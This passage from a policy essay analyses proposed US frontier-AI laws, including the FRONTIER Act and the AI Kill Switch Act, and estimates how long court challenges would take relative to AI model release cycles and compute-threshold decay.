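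If Congress passed this bill in July 2027, it would also cut short the state example. The company could ask the judge to hold that federal law had displaced the state law, so it would no longer need to argue about free speech.

A separate bill from the same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the trigger could be a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

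The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power but set a higher threshold, a risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could readily argue in court that the FRONTIER Act reserves that power for the Commerce Secretary.

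The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. According to a November article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Someone would almost certainly challenge such a law immediately. A company ordered to stop its main business could easily show irreparable harm, so an injunction would be considerably more likely than in the federal example.

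None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed that bill as also in committee. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but warned that the process might not be quick.

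A rough base rate supports that warning. The table of 24 laws contains only one American statute from after 2006. The laws on TikTok and on intimate images bring the total to three in the 20 years from 2007 to 2026. The formula used earlier, (3+1)/(20+2), then gives an 18 percent chance of a major federal technology law in any one year. The chance of a frontier-model statute should be lower, because it is only one kind of technology law, but Congress is under unusually strong pressure to act, so one in five is a fair estimate for such a statute in 2027.

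### How many models later?

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025, and its customers were using Claude Fable 5 by June 2026. A new generation has therefore arrived every 13 or 14 months. If that pace holds and the middle dates are right, about three generations will pass between the federal statute's adoption and its settlement, nearly four for the state law, and four and a half for the Commission's fine. In the high cases, about six will pass.

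Smaller updates come much faster. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, about one version-number step every two months. At that rate, there would be more than 20 steps before the federal statute was settled. Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so these counts are only a rough measure of progress.

These counts of model generations may also be too low. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI does shorten the research behind each new model, the past gap between generations is a poor guide to future gaps. Halving the gap would fit about six generations into the federal example's 40 months.

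A rule can survive these delays if it does not depend on the details of a particular model. A duty to publish a safety framework makes as much sense for the sixth generation of models as for the first, but a numerical threshold goes out of date faster. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve five times in 40 months, a 32-fold fall. If a model needed 10^26 operations when the president signed the federal statute, one that needed only about 3 × 10^24 could match it by the time the courts finished with the statute. That is well below the statute's threshold and also below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

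The trend comes from older and smaller models and may not have continued. The largest developers would also stay above the threshold because they keep using more computing power. But smaller developers could eventually train models as capable as the ones that worried Congress in 2026 without being covered.

### Companies rarely wait for the last court

Companies often obey rules long before courts have finished with them, so settlement dates may matter little. Minnesota's ban changed Grok while the ban's validity was undecided, and Google changed its search results seven years before it lost its final appeal.

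The penalties explain much of this behaviour. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. In the middle federal example, 853 days pass between the start of the main duties and the final ruling. A developer that refused to publish a safety framework for that whole time, without an injunction, would risk up to $853 million if it lost, far more than the cost of writing the framework.

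So the application date is the better guide to when most developers will start to comply. The settlement date matters more when compliance is expensive or hard to reverse. While a law's validity is in doubt, a company might publish a framework but refuse to delete a model or cancel a training run. The settlement date may also affect other people's investments. The continuous assessments in the FRONTIER Act require private organisations with rare expertise, and founders may hesitate to build one while a court is deciding whether anyone has to hire it. The duty to use these organisations starts only after the first licence is granted, so a lawsuit could delay that duty even without an injunction.

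### What an emergency speeds up

The July attack on Hugging Face got Congress's attention. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calling the situation "a four-alarm fire". The sponsors had turned a 269-page discussion draft into a shorter bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as very fast for Congress.

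But the draft dates from June, and the text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, probably before the incident became public. The emergency seems to have helped bills that already existed, but they had not reached a vote by September. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass his bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

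A worse incident could produce a law much faster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive eight months after the London bombings, but the courts still took another 97 months to annul the directive.

Courts move quickly when an order is causing harm that can't be undone later. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government first went to court, because newspapers could not publish in the meantime. A developer could ask for similar speed if the government had shut down its leading model, but not if it only had to write an annual report. An emergency is therefore likely to bring forward the adoption of a new AI law, and the ruling on any shutdown order under it, by much more than it brings forward the date when courts resolve challenges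 to the law's ordinary duties.

### Writing a law that courts can settle sooner

Legislators control some of the factors that determine when rules take effect. The TikTok dispute took eight months with a direct route to an appeals court and a firm deadline. If a challenge to the federal statute in the example took as long, it would end in June 2028, a month before the main duties began. Providing for this kind of review would save 29 months, more than any other single drafting choice.

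The FRONTIER Act would speed up only lawsuits that challenge emergency orders. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., would hear all of them and would have to set a schedule within ten days. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit. Both courts would have to move quickly, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The most likely challenge, a free-speech claim against the publishing duties, could start in an ordinary trial court anywhere in the country.

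Even under the fast route, the Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order. The developer could demand a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and a decision would be due within 30 days. The government's June ban on two Anthropic models lasted 19 days. Under this bill, a provisional order of that length could end without a judge examining the evidence.

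A fast decision can also limit what a court resolves, as the narrow TikTok ruling showed. In xAI's California case, evidence about how consumers use the disclosures could still change the result, and a court with a deadline might never see such evidence. A quick ruling would probably settle whether Congress can require safety frameworks at all, but leave arguments about particular requirements for later.

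Legislators can also decide in advance what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies a serious risk in the FRONTIER Act. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on similar state duties could remain permanently, leaving neither in force. An ordinary severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when one part is struck down, would make this result more likely, although the post attributes the risk to the lack of such language. American courts already tend to preserve the rest of a law. The bill needs a sentence that ends the ban on state duties if the matching federal duties are struck down. States could then enforce their own laws without waiting for Congress to act again.

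Letting officials update technical terms is also useful. The FRONTIER Act directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This is much faster than passing a new statute. Since *Loper Bright*, it also helps that Congress would grant this discretion expressly. A developer could still challenge each update, but a court could annul the update without affecting the statute.

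The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, evidently because sponsors wanted to protect small developers from creeping regulation. This limit is the weakness, because if dangerous capabilities need less computing power every year, officials will want to lower them and would have to go back to Congress to do it. The AI Act handles this better, since it lets the Commission designate models below its threshold.
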